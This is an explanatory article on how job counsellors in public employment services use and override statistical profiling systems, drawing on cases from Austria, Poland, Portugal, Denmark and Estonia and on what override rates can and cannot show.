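# Counsellors and automated decision systems: second opinions, disagreement as feedback, and professional autonomy

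## What is a second opinion from an automated system, and what does the counsellor decide?

A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, advises them and assigns some of them to training, coaching or job-search help. Such help is called a support programme, or an active labour market programme in economics. Counsellors, whom many sources call caseworkers or advisers, interview job seekers, agree action plans with them, suggest vacancies and decide who gets a place on a programme. In many countries, a statistical system now estimates each job seeker's prospects and may suggest what to do. Its output is a second opinion when the counsellor can weigh it against their own judgement and set it aside.

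Counsellors allocate scarce resources, including their own time. In Greece each counsellor had an average of 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. Meeting each client once for half an hour would take a counsellor more than nine weeks, at seven hours of meetings a day. The World Bank reports in *AI in public employment services* that more than half of Greek job seekers never meet a counsellor, and that meetings may last less than 15 minutes. Greece is probably worse off than most, but many other European services are also short of resources. Of the 32 that Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *Trends in PES*, 24 named limited resources as a current challenge and 20 had cut staff between 2023 and 2025.

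College advisors in the United States do comparable work. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Georgia State University in which three advisors at a time looked after a group that began with 520 students, or roughly 170 each. Software showed the advisors, but not the students, a predicted level of academic risk. The advisors also reviewed degree plans and held regular meetings, then recorded what they had done using a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a course schedule or sending the student to see an instructor. The software could flag a student, but the advisor had to find out what was wrong and choose a remedy.

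### One job seeker, from registration to decision

Marta, an invented job seeker, is 52 and has just lost her job as a bookkeeper. She registers online and enters her education, last occupation, region and any health limitations. The agency adds her earlier periods of unemployment from its own files.

The system then profiles her, meaning it predicts her prospects from data on past cases. Most agencies have used logistic regression for this. The model gives each characteristic a weight, estimated from what happened to former clients. It adds the weighted characteristics into a sum, z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Marta's z is about −0.4, which gives her a 40% chance of finding work within six months.

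More complex models seem to predict only slightly better than simple ones. Pieterson (2025), in *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, reports a comparison that the Estonian service ran while building its own tool. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who had the predicted outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.703, and the best machine-learning model scored 0.717.

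Marta's agency has set a cut-off at 50%. People below it get an early meeting and a recommendation for a twelve-week coaching programme, while people above it get online tools and an appointment only if they are still out of work after six months. When the counsellor opens Marta's file, it shows a 40% chance and a recommendation for coaching. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) describes a similar system in the Netherlands, where job seekers who scored under 50 out of 100 had an early interview and those who scored higher began with digital services alone.

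At the meeting, Marta mentions that a dental practice has promised her a full-time post when its bookkeeper retires in five weeks. The database has no field for this. The counsellor believes her, gives the place on the coaching course to somebody else, and books a phone call with her for six weeks' time.

This is an override (some sources say deviation), a decision that differs from the system's recommendation. The counsellor could make it because the rules allowed discretion, which is room to decide a case on its merits. Suppose the counsellor also records the reason, and the agency later checks whether Marta started work. Information about the decision, the reason or the outcome becomes feedback only when somebody uses it to correct or retrain the system.

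The override does not show that the model was wrong. If the 40% estimate is sound, about 40 of every 100 people with Marta's data will find work within six months, but all 100 fall below the cut-off. The model cannot distinguish those 40 from the other 60. Desiere and colleagues explain that a profiling model assigns each person the average prospects of people who share their characteristics. It therefore errs in both directions, and more often for some groups than others. A migrant who goes on to find a job is more likely than a non-migrant who does so to have been wrongly labelled "high-risk" at the start, because migrants on average take longer to find work.

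### From a prediction to a recommendation

A prediction is a claim about what is likely to happen, and a recommendation is about what the counsellor should do. The agency had to choose a cut-off and assume that coaching helps people like Marta to turn her 40% into a recommendation for a coaching course.

The cut-off is a policy choice. VDAB, the employment service of Flanders, groups people by their chance of finding work within six months: red below 35%, orange from 35% to 49.9%, yellow from 50% to 64.9% and green from 65%. Its counsellors give priority to the red group and to people who can't be scored because data are missing, and they help everyone else as capacity allows. Marta's chance is 40% in both places, but in Flanders she would be orange and might wait, because the two agencies differ in how much help they can give and whom they want to reach first.

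The assumption about coaching is less well supported. A low chance of finding work does not imply that a given programme will raise it, and Desiere and colleagues noted that agencies often lacked tests of which programmes work for whom. By 2019 the United States and Austria had shifted support towards people with middling prospects, partly because programmes may help them more than those with the worst prospects. The OECD found tools for matching people to programmes in 34% of employment services and profiling tools in 78%.

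A counsellor can therefore accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols in its formal model for the prediction, the recommended treatment and the treatment the client receives. The counsellor controls only the last. The separation also matters in practice, because a log that records only "counsellor deviated" does not distinguish counsellors who doubted the 40% prediction from those who doubted the recommended course.

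### When does a system advise, and when does it decide?

A system is advisory if someone who can reject its output reviews the case before the output takes effect. The countries in the 2019 comparison differed a good deal on this test. In Ireland and the United States, the score automatically influenced when people were contacted or which services they were assigned to. American states, for example, ranked benefit claimants by how likely they were to use up their entitlement and referred them from the top of the list until the places ran out. Dutch counsellors had to invite people with low scores, but could also give extra help to people with high ones. Austria's design let counsellors move a client to another group, and counsellors in Sweden and Denmark could ignore the tool altogether.

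A single system can both advise and decide. Estonian counsellors weighed about 45 indicators by hand, from work history to local labour-market conditions, until a machine-learning tool was introduced in 2020. *OTT2* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, describes the tool's successor. The new version advises counsellors by updating each prediction as circumstances change and showing them the main factors behind it. But a pilot scheduled from April 2026 also removes mandatory counselling for the roughly 20% of new job seekers with the lowest predicted risk. For them, the system decides whether a routine meeting happens, however it is officially described, and a counsellor who never meets a client has little chance to notice what the data lack.

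The Estonian agency justifies the change by the model's accuracy, which it puts at over 95% for the first version and expects to be 98% for the second. Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, and it can be high simply because most people have the same outcome. If 95 out of 100 clients avoid a bad outcome, a model that predicts this for everyone is 95% accurate without distinguishing between any of them. Before dropping the meetings, one would want to know how many of the "lowest-risk" fifth stay out of work for a long time.

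A system can also drift from advising to deciding without any change in the rules. In *Time to Question if We Should*, Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report a worry that the Austrian system's second opinion may become the first opinion in daily use. They add that if managers present the output as neutral and train staff not to question it, a process that includes a human can end up fully automated. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Agreement alone doesn't show this bias, since a counsellor may examine Marta's case and agree with the system that coaching is the right choice. Time pressure is a separate cause. A counsellor with 15 minutes for a client may know that the score deserves a second look but have no time to give it one.

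### Why agencies want the system and keep the counsellor

Agencies want to reach people before a long spell without work makes things worse, and they want to avoid what economists call deadweight, the cost of help that a client did not need. Simple rules serve both aims poorly. Until October 2018, the Flemish service aimed to reach job seekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve, although a young person was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same education. Counsellors can do better than such a rule, but interviewing everybody takes time, and a statistical model costs less per case.

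Automated systems are also attractive because a model always gives the same data the same score, while two counsellors may treat the same client differently. Delobelle and colleagues report that the stated motives varied by country. The Dutch service could not afford face-to-face help for everyone. Poland wanted to rationalise spending and tailor its services, and Austria wanted, among other things, to make the distribution of funding less arbitrary by standardising it.

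One reason to keep a human involved is that an automated system may lack relevant information. Schechtman and colleagues give an example, based on a real student, who told an advisor that a medical condition ruled out walking long distances. The advisor put together a timetable with classrooms close to one another, and the student earned high grades that semester. That remedy would hardly have been apparent from administrative records. A client who loses a place on a course also needs somebody who can explain the decision and answer for it. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act also require that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

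Leaving the final decision to a human also makes the system easier to introduce. Employment services told Pieterson that profiling was a natural first use of AI, in part because staff still made the final decision, which limited the risks. That reasoning holds only to the extent that staff really do decide. If an agency accepts a cruder model because it expects counsellors to catch the mistakes, it is relying on their attention to keep the system safe.

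Professional autonomy is a profession's authority to decide by its own knowledge and standards, and to answer for the result. Keeping a human in the process does not by itself preserve it, because that person may have only discretion, which is narrower. Marta's counsellor, for example, may be free to override one recommendation while managers and software designers decide what counts as a good reason for doing so. Participants in the workshop behind *Time to Question if We Should* objected to seeing the counsellor as a mere gatekeeper to resources, and some saw the job as mediating between system and client.

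Giving counsellors autonomy does not necessarily give their clients power, however. Tuite (2026), in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, argues that human oversight has come to mean human override, which preserves the official's authority but gives the unemployed person little part in interpreting the data. In a Slovenian pilot of a labour-market information tool, with 14 counsellors and 24 unemployed people, the counsellors liked the technology but thought they should control access to the information. The unemployed people wanted to see it themselves, with a counsellor's help. The groups were small, but the finding suggests that counsellors do not always speak for their clients.

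### The tension in the arrangement

An automated system saves time and makes decisions more consistent only if counsellors mostly follow it, but they are also there to correct the algorithm, which means sometimes overriding it. Tschiatschek and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two decision-makers. A strategic decision-maker, such as a minister or the head of an agency, picks the algorithm to serve a social goal, perhaps lower unemployment among women. A practical decision-maker, the counsellor, decides each case. If nothing constrains the counsellors, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which goals the system serves, because counsellors can replace every recommendation with their own choice. They prove that even when counsellors may change only a small fraction of recommendations, an agency that ignores how counsellors will use that freedom can pick the wrong algorithm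 for its own goals.

If counsellors review the system's decisions on 1,000 job seekers and override none, the agency could remove them from this step without changing any decision. If they reassess everyone from scratch and override 400, the agency has paid for two procedures, and people with identical data may get different help depending on who interviewed them. Most agencies presumably hope for something in between, but they cannot tell from the number of overrides whether they have it. Fifty overrides could be like Marta's, each freeing a place for someone who needs it, or they could rest on a hunch about foreign surnames and be worse than none.

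## How did Austria plan to combine its algorithm with its counsellors?

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned in some detail how counsellors would work with a statistical model. The idea dates from about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than funding for support programmes, according to Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*. AMS commissioned the model from a Vienna research firm, Synthesis Forschung, and began testing it in November 2018. Its official name was the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), but in the Austrian debate it was called "the AMS algorithm". The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, before the nationwide launch, so the surviving records mostly describe what was intended.

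### From a client's file to one of three groups

AMS's chairman, Herbert Buchinger, explained the method in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to the national equal-treatment ombud. The data came from files AMS already held, chiefly social insurance records of past jobs and the details job seekers give when they register. The developers worked from the histories of 1.2 million clients and kept 13 characteristics. These include gender, age, citizenship, education, occupation, health, the regional labour market and several facts about the previous four years, such as whether the person had a job for at least 75% of that time. Most are coarse categories, with three bands for age, two for occupation ("production" or "services") and two for health (impairment present or absent). Care duties count only for women, because AMS found that they made no difference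 to men's chances.

The model is a logistic regression, like the one that scored Marta. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the version Synthesis published subtracts 0.14 from the weighted sum for women. This deduction, which would lower a chance of 54% to about 50.5%, drew much of the public criticism.

AMS predicted whether clients would meet a short-term and a long-term employment goal, and counted only unsubsidised work towards either. It made separate predictions for four populations: people with a complete four-year record, young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers. It also made them at twelve points in a spell of unemployment, from the first day to the 48th month, so there were 96 versions (2 × 4 × 12). AMS used the two predictions to sort clients into three groups.

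| Group | Predicted chance | Counselling | Programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (high) | At least 66% for three months' work within seven months | AMS service desk, little contact | No long courses |
| B (middling) | Everyone else | AMS counsellor, more contact | Main focus of spending |
| C (low) | Under 25% for six months' work within two years | AMS counsellor or an outside provider | Intensive counselling, fewer costly programmes |

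Marte-Huainigg's *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff, gives the example of a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been out of work for nine to twelve months. The model gave him a 25% chance of reaching the short-term goal and a 36% chance of reaching the long-term one. The first figure was too low for group A and the second too high for group C, so he was in group B.

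A few rules overrode the calculation. Everyone under 18 went into group B, nobody under 25 could be placed in group C, and a firm job offer put an adult in group A. Marta's promised job would therefore have counted in Austria if someone had entered it in her file.

AMS wanted to keep group A out of long courses because it believed that these prolonged unemployment for people who would soon have found work anyway. Allhutter and colleagues say group C would get fewer support measures. Buchinger's principle, however, was that people with worse prospects should get more intensive help, and he expected the outside providers to offer at least twice as much contact as AMS's own counsellors. Both accounts can be right, since group C would get more counselling and less training. Buchinger conceded that low chances might shut some people out of individual programmes, although women, older people and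 disabled people would keep the schemes reserved for them.

### What the precision figures show

For 2018, Synthesis reported a precision of 80–84% in group A and 81–91% in group C. Precision is the share of people placed in a group who turn out to belong there. At 80%, 80 of every 100 people in group A reach the short-term goal. This is evidence that the model could identify some people with very good or very poor prospects.

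The cut-offs do much of the work, however. If the probabilities are sound, more than 75 of every 100 people in group C must miss the long-term goal, because the group contains only people whose chance of reaching it is under 25%. Buchinger wrote that AMS had set the cut-offs so as to reach the precision it reported, and that the hit rate fell steadily towards the middle of the range. (Synthesis had earlier presented the cut-offs as the result of a statistical procedure for balancing the two kinds of error.)

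Precision also ignores people the model wrongly left out of a group. Allhutter and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Their percentages imply the following numbers for 100 clients, 30 of whom belong in group A. One model puts 30 people in the group, 24 of them correctly, and the other puts 10 people in it, 8 of them correctly. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first misses 6 people who belonged in the group and the second misses 22.

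The published figures included something close to the second model. For clients in Vienna with fragmented careers, at the start of a spell, Synthesis reported 80% precision for group A but a group share of 0%. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works asked how that was possible. AMS (2019) replied that the group contained people, but so few that their share rounded to zero.

AMS rejected the broader criticism, arguing that group B was only the remainder and so contained no prediction that could prove false. That is true of the design, but a person in B who would have found work quickly without help may still take up a place on a course. Synthesis published no precision figure for B, and published figures for only nine selected combinations of population and milestone.

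High precision in group C is partly a bad sign. Austria's Ombudsman Board observed that if pessimistic forecasts kept coming true, the agency's support had evidently not improved those people's prospects.

### The "second opinion" and the counsellor's part in it

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the first paper from the developer, Synthesis, documents the variables and the estimation method. Allhutter and colleagues found nothing in it about how counsellors would use the result. Synthesis addressed this in a companion paper in May 2019, after public bodies had begun to ask questions. The firm called the output a "second opinion" rather than an automated decision, and warned against letting it become the "first opinion".

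AMS adopted the phrase. It wrote to epicenter.works in August 2019 that counsellors should compare the computed value with their own impression of the client, including motivation, informal skills, and professional and private contacts, which the model left out. Two years later, the labour minister, Martin Kocher, told parliament much the same in Kocher (2021), saying that counsellors kept the responsibility because only they could judge things like motivation.

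In medicine, a second opinion normally comes from someone who assesses the patient independently after a first doctor has formed a view. AMAS fitted that description poorly. Its score usually appeared in a new client's file the day after the case opened, so a counsellor who met the client later could see it before forming any opinion. The score also depended partly on details that counsellors had entered themselves. Marte-Huainigg warned in slides that a wrong entry, such as an outdated job offer, could distort the score in either direction.

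A question-and-answer script from December 2019, AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, told counsellors to discuss the result with clients, offer a printout, name the two characteristics that had most influenced the result, and ask clients how they rated their own chances. If a client asked why the score was so low, the counsellor was to reply that it came from a probability calculation and was not a personal assessment. If the client asked whether the score could change, the counsellor was to add that the counsellor's assessment always counted for more than the computer's.

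Counsellors would have found the score harder to explain than it appears from the script. About 30% of clients had incomplete records, and the system listed no influential characteristics for them. For the rest, according to the slides, the listed characteristics were conspicuous but had not caused the classification. A counsellor who followed both the script and the slides would have told clients what had most affected their score while knowing that AMS did not consider it the cause.

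Counsellors could override the score by entering a different group and their reasons in a separate field beside the computer's group. Buchinger promised written guidelines for overrides. Some of the criteria would address known weaknesses of the model, and other, "soft" criteria would draw on counsellors' experience and intuition. Counsellors would also tell clients why they had overridden the score, and the reasons would appear in the report that clients receive when they ask what data AMS holds on them.

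In a leaflet, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), the social affairs ministry told the public that the counsellor always decided which group a client belonged to. The training slides list exceptions. Counsellors could not depart from the fixed rules on age and job offers, or move a client down to group C on their own judgement. Outside assessors would first test and interview the client in a "perspective check", and their finding prevailed if they disagreed with the counsellor. This made it easier to override the model in a client's favour than against it, at least for clients on the border between B and C.

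The slides also show that AMS's performance targets for 2020 used only the groups assigned by the computer. One target, for example, concerned how long cases outside group C lasted, and someone whom a counsellor had moved from C to B still did not count towards it. This kept offices from improving their results by relabelling difficult clients, but it also meant that the agency measured its performance as if counsellors had never overridden the computer.

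### An objective score that needs correcting

Allhutter and colleagues found a contradiction in how AMS defended the system. The agency responded to allegations of bias by saying that the score was as objective as possible and followed people's real chances in the labour market. But when critics pointed to what the score left out, it said counsellors would correct for this. The second argument makes the counsellor what Allhutter and colleagues call a "social corrective", who makes up for the model's weaknesses and takes responsibility for the outcome.

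The two answers are statistically compatible, because a score can be sound for a group and wrong for one of its members, as with Marta. The slides for staff stated plainly that the system made no statement about the individual. But counsellors have to justify departing from a number that management calls objective, but not accepting it. They also cannot easily tell which scores are wrong, because a few coarse characteristics reveal little about how the model has misjudged a particular person.

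Correcting the score also takes time. A counsellor who did everything AMS asked would explain the classification, hear the client's view, consider what the data left out and justify any change, all in meetings that were already short. Yet the government expected the system to save staff and money. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed?*, a summary of its 2020 technology assessment, concludes that counselling would become more efficient only if counsellors mostly adopted the computed classification by routine. Allhutter and Mager (2021), in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?*, thought uncritical adoption likely for the same reason.

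According to its script, AMS planned to find some of the time by having outside providers take over the intensive counselling of group C, which would free its own staff for group B and for placing people in jobs. It is unknown whether that would have been enough. The researchers based their forecast on documents, more than 134 by the count in Cech's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), and did not observe counsellors at work. I think most readers of the script would find the forecast plausible, given how much the agency was adding to each meeting.

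### Does the combination beat either one alone?

Buchinger argued that a hit rate of 80% or 85% meant little unless it was compared with how well counsellors would judge on their own. He wrote that the combination of algorithm and counsellor "certainly" gave the best results. AMS repeated this claim to epicenter.works four months later in almost the same words. Neither letter includes any figures to support it.

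The nearest thing to evidence is a pilot that Buchinger described in answer to a different question. AMS compared early versions of the predictions with assessments by counsellors who knew the cases. The counsellors agreed with the algorithm in three out of four cases, and when they disagreed, they tended to be slightly more pessimistic. AMS introduced the perspective check in response.

The agreement rate does not show who was right in the quarter of cases where counsellor and model disagreed. In a simplified example, 1,000 clients produce 250 disagreements, and exactly one side is right each time. If the counsellors are right in 150 of them, letting them overrule the model adds 50 correct classifications. If they are right in only 100, it removes 50. To find out which side was right more often, AMS needed to record both judgements, wait up to two years and compare each with what happened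 to the client. Buchinger reported no such comparison. The agency added a check only on downgrades, as though pessimistic counsellors were the more likely source of error. That may have been a sensible precaution, but the pilot had not established that they were.

### What would have happened to an override?

AMS planned to record overrides, as the separate field, the space for reasons and the promised data-access reports indicate. The slides do not make it compulsory for counsellors to give reasons.

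It is much less clear whether anyone would have used those records to improve the model. AMS told epicenter.works that the only "training" was updating the model's empirical basis each year. Buchinger described checking predictions against actual employment each year and adjusting the weights where necessary. If a counsellor corrected a fact in the file, such as a client's education, the next calculation would use the correction. But the calculation could not take into account a counsellor's judgement that a client was unusually motivated. According to the script used with clients, nobody could otherwise intervene in the calculation.

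Epicenter.works asked whether people could report errors and how quickly new versions would reflect those reports. AMS replied that a worldwide community corrected bugs in the open-source programs Synthesis used, and that the agency compared past forecasts with outcomes. It added that the algorithm gave the best results when combined with counsellors' checks and corrections. It did not say whether new versions of the model would use those corrections.

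The agency's two 2019 letters, its script and its slides do not describe any way for the model to be updated using overrides or the reasons for them. The first developer's paper does not discuss counsellors' use of the system, and what Allhutter and colleagues report of the second concerns explaining overrides to clients. The Academy's published summary recommends rights of objection, public consultation and training for counsellors, but does not mention learning from overrides. These documents therefore do not establish whether AMS intended to learn from them.

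Even without a deliberate plan, overrides would have affected the model indirectly. Suppose a counsellor moves a client from C to B and finds her a place on a course, and she then gets a job. The yearly update would include her employment and, if she became unemployed again, her participation in the course. It would not show that a counsellor had rejected the forecast before she found work.

Counsellors could also ask questions and make suggestions in forums on an internal platform that AMS had run since November 2018, and each regional organisation had named a contact person for the system. In its leaflet, the ministry promised regular reports on how AMAS worked in practice, so that problems could be fixed quickly. In March 2020 AMS was still preparing the accompanying research. Kocher told parliament that an evaluation had been due to start only with the nationwide launch, and that none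 was taking place because the system was not in use.

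## How often do counsellors overrule the system, and what holds them back?

From May 2014 to June 2019, Poland's roughly 340 local employment offices used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The labour ministry counted how often counsellors changed the result, and early on they did so in about 6 of every 1,000 cases. Austria never launched its system nationally, so nobody could count how often counsellors there would have rejected the group it assigned.

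### Poland's three profiles

The Polish system was a scored questionnaire rather than a statistical forecast of a client's chance of finding work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how it worked. Software filled in 8 of the 24 answers from the client's file, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor interviewed the client and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. The software then gave the answers points, calculated one score for "distance from the labour market" and another for "job readiness", and assigned a profile. The ministry adjusted the formula until about 60% of people landed in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, and later changed those targets to 70% and 15%.

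Profile I was for people with the best prospects, who could get limited support. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes. Those in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, could not use the regular programmes, and local offices seldom ran the special ones meant for them. Clients had no formal way to appeal against their profile.

The profiling regulation, Minister Pracy i Polityki Społecznej's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), let an office set a new profile if the client's circumstances changed and either the office or the client thought the change justified it. The office had to set a new profile if the client was still out of work when the action plan expired, after at most 180 days in profile I, 540 in profile II and 720 in profile III. In both cases the office assessed the client again rather than overriding the existing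 profile. The regulation does not mention rejecting a profile that the software has just computed.

The software let counsellors change a client's profile if they typed a justification. The ministry's handbook said they could do so when they sensed that a client's attitude did not match the answers. Officials feared that people would lie to get onto programmes, and advised counsellors to keep the questionnaire hidden from clients. In that passage, at least, the override is meant to guard against dishonest clients rather than to correct a bad formula.

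In a 2015 letter to the heads of employment offices, the ministry reported that counsellors had changed 0.58% of profiles, or about 1 in 170, and that 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Profiling began on 27 May 2014, so these figures cover nineteen months at most. Later research also found a low share of corrected profiles, below 4%.

About half of the counsellors had used the option, though rarely, so not knowing about it cannot be the main explanation for the low rate. The average caseload in 2014 was 234 clients. If every counsellor had profiled that many people once, changing 0.58% of the profiles would come to 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who made any.

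Parliament abolished profiling from June 2019, for reasons that had little to do with how counsellors used it. In June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that a statute, not a minister's regulation, should have specified which personal data the system could use. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that the ombudsman, the data protection authority and the state audit office had also criticised profiling. In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all the offices whether they could still identify clients who were far from the labour market, and all 317 that replied said they could. One had replaced profile I with the letter A, profile II with B and C, and profile III with D.

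### Why overrides were rare

The Polish evidence mostly suggests that counsellors left profiles unchanged even when they doubted them. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 87.8% thought the list of programmes for each profile unsuitable. Offices could give either answer and still think most clients were correctly classified, but Delobelle and colleagues report that staff accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong.

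Counsellors had little time for each interview. According to ministry statistics, the average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. With 16 questions to ask, that left 15 to 20 seconds for each. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, or at least seven hours of interviews. Part of the rush came from the launch, when offices had to profile existing clients as well as new ones. Scattered records can also take up a counsellor's time. *A case study of the practical use of a case management system* (Hertz and Zoorob, 2022) cites research at one of Denmark's largest job centres, where each caseworker had 230 to 250 cases and had to piece together information from more than 20 IT systems and organisations.

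Overriding the profile also took more work than accepting it, because only an override required a written justification. If typing one took two minutes, it would have lengthened the average Polish interview by almost 40%.

Counsellors also had reason to fear blame. When they changed a profile, the software displayed a warning that it registered all such changes, and the ministry could inspect them. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* (2019) reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Changing a profile was riskier than accepting it, because a counsellor who chose a bad replacement had put the reasons in writing and could not blame the computer.

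Even a counsellor with time and courage may be unable to see that a result is wrong. The Polish ministry refused to disclose its formula until a court ruled against it in 2016, so counsellors could check the answers but had little basis for judging how the software had weighed them. Documentation does not always solve this problem. *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, by Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues, found that the formal documentation for the Danish employment agency's risk model diverged from the code used to tune it.

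Some counsellors also found the profiles convenient. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to take care of people in profile III was a "big plus", because she could spend the time on people she could help. Offices with better job-placement figures received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. Moving a difficult client from profile III to profile II would have given the counsellor more work and probably no reward.

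Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on the counsellors. According to Flaszyńska, staff complained that a profile prevented them from helping someone, although they had assigned the profile themselves and could have changed it. She thinks their training did too little to present profiling as an aid to judgement, and that many came to treat it as a bureaucratic duty. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on machines. She adds the influence of policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

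It is impossible to tell from the Polish figures how much each cause mattered, because counsellors everywhere faced the same warning and had to give a written reason. But national rules cannot be the whole explanation. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer's result was final in many areas but only one part of a broader diagnosis in others, so local managers and working habits must have made some difference.

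### Getting round the system without an override

Polish counsellors had considerable influence over a profile before the software computed it. The questionnaire asked clients what made it hard for them to take up work, and counsellors had to match the reply to a list of 22 answers. Homelessness and a criminal record were not on the list, although clients often mentioned them. One counsellor said that for a homeless client she ticked "too much competition" if the main obstacle seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor job-search skills and self-presentation if it seemed to be hygiene. Another approach was to ask whether the client also had a problem that was on the list, such as poor health.

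Counsellors also decided how to ask the questions and whether to ask them. Some read them aloud and others explained them in their own words. Some skipped a question when they thought they knew the answer, perhaps inferring that a client who had refused job offers lacked motivation. If a client would move abroad only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as readiness to move.

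Much of this is ordinary interpretation, which counsellors could not avoid when the form lacked the right box. It becomes a workaround when a counsellor chooses an answer to produce a particular profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found something close to this in one office, where the aim was to get homeless clients into profile III regardless of their points. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the client's wishes. The ministry's records do not show whether an answer was honest or chosen for its effect.

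Clients could also manipulate the result. The questionnaire began to circulate online, and Flaszyńska writes that some people gave answers designed to put them in profile III, so that staff would lose interest in them. Many had registered for reasons other than finding work. In the first half of 2019, 41% of new registrants named health insurance as their main reason. A counsellor who accepted profile III for such a person may have done so more because the client wanted it than because the counsellor agreed with the system's assessment.

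Counsellors could also leave a client's profile unchanged and still redirect the help it was supposed to allocate. The law allowed offices, in exceptional cases, to give people in profile I the programmes meant for profile II. One senior manager told staff to use this exception for motivated clients, because they would find jobs and raise the office's results, a practice he called "picking raisins".

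A counsellor can also keep information out of the system. Hertz and Zoorob describe a study by Petersen and colleagues of Danish caseworkers who sorted clients into their own categories but did not record the categories. The caseworkers worried about how recording them would affect clients, and expected statistical or AI projects to misunderstand or misuse the categories.

Hidden discretion can also harm clients. One counsellor steered a homeless man into profile III, and he lost access to most programmes, probably without knowing which answers the counsellor had ticked.

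### Systems with a score but nothing to override

Overrides are harder to define in the system used by Portugal's employment service. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) explains that the system rates people's risk of long-term unemployment (at least twelve months out of work) as low, medium or high, based on economic trends and personal details such as age, profession and time unemployed. Counsellors then choose the remedy, such as retraining, help with a CV or job-search training. Because the system doesn't recommend a remedy, a counsellor who thinks a "high" rating is mistaken can choose help as though it were "low" without contradicting any recommendation.

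Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, studied how Portuguese counsellors perceived and used the score. They looked at whether counsellors stayed attached to decisions or detached themselves, and found that data-driven decision-making was complicated to put into practice in a public agency. One could measure the score's influence by comparing the help counsellors give to similar clients just above and just below the line between two risk categories. If the help is much the same, counsellors are probably giving the category little weight.

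The Portuguese researchers also tested whether explaining the score would help. In a field experiment, Wan, Belo and colleagues gave counsellors a machine-learning model as a decision aid (*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, 2024). They argue that an explanation can draw a counsellor's attention to a factor that conflicts with an existing belief, and away from other relevant factors. For example, if a counsellor believes that age is decisive and the explanation lists a client's age as lowering the risk, the counsellor may focus on age and overlook a long gap in employment. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), which also reports a field experiment, concludes that explanations based on individual factors let prior beliefs influence decisions. Explanations could therefore increase overrides without improving them.

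Seidelin and colleagues found that Denmark's national model relies on job seekers' own estimates of how long they will take to find work, so a counsellor who doubts the score may be doubting the client's optimism.

*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared selection by algorithm, by counsellors and by job seekers themselves in Flanders. The algorithm selected only a small fraction of the people in the sample. An override rate covers only cases in which the system played a part, so it would leave out most of these assignments.

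### Reading an override rate

Suppose that a share *e* of a system's results are wrong, that counsellors override a share *c* of the wrong results, and that they also override a share *f* of the right ones. The override rate is then

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

An agency that knows only r cannot work out the other three. Suppose r is 0.6%, close to Poland's rate, and assume for simplicity that counsellors never override a correct result. The system might be wrong in 1% of cases, with counsellors catching 60% of the errors, or wrong in 30% of cases, with counsellors catching 2%. Both situations produce 6 overrides per 1,000 cases, but the first leaves 4 errors uncorrected and the second leaves 294.

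Workarounds can also keep the number of overrides low. Suppose a system would get 300 of 1,000 cases wrong if counsellors entered honest answers, but they prevent 290 of those errors by adjusting what they enter. They then formally override 6 of the remaining 10. The log would look the same as the accurate system's, so an agency might praise the formula without knowing that its staff are correcting for the errors.

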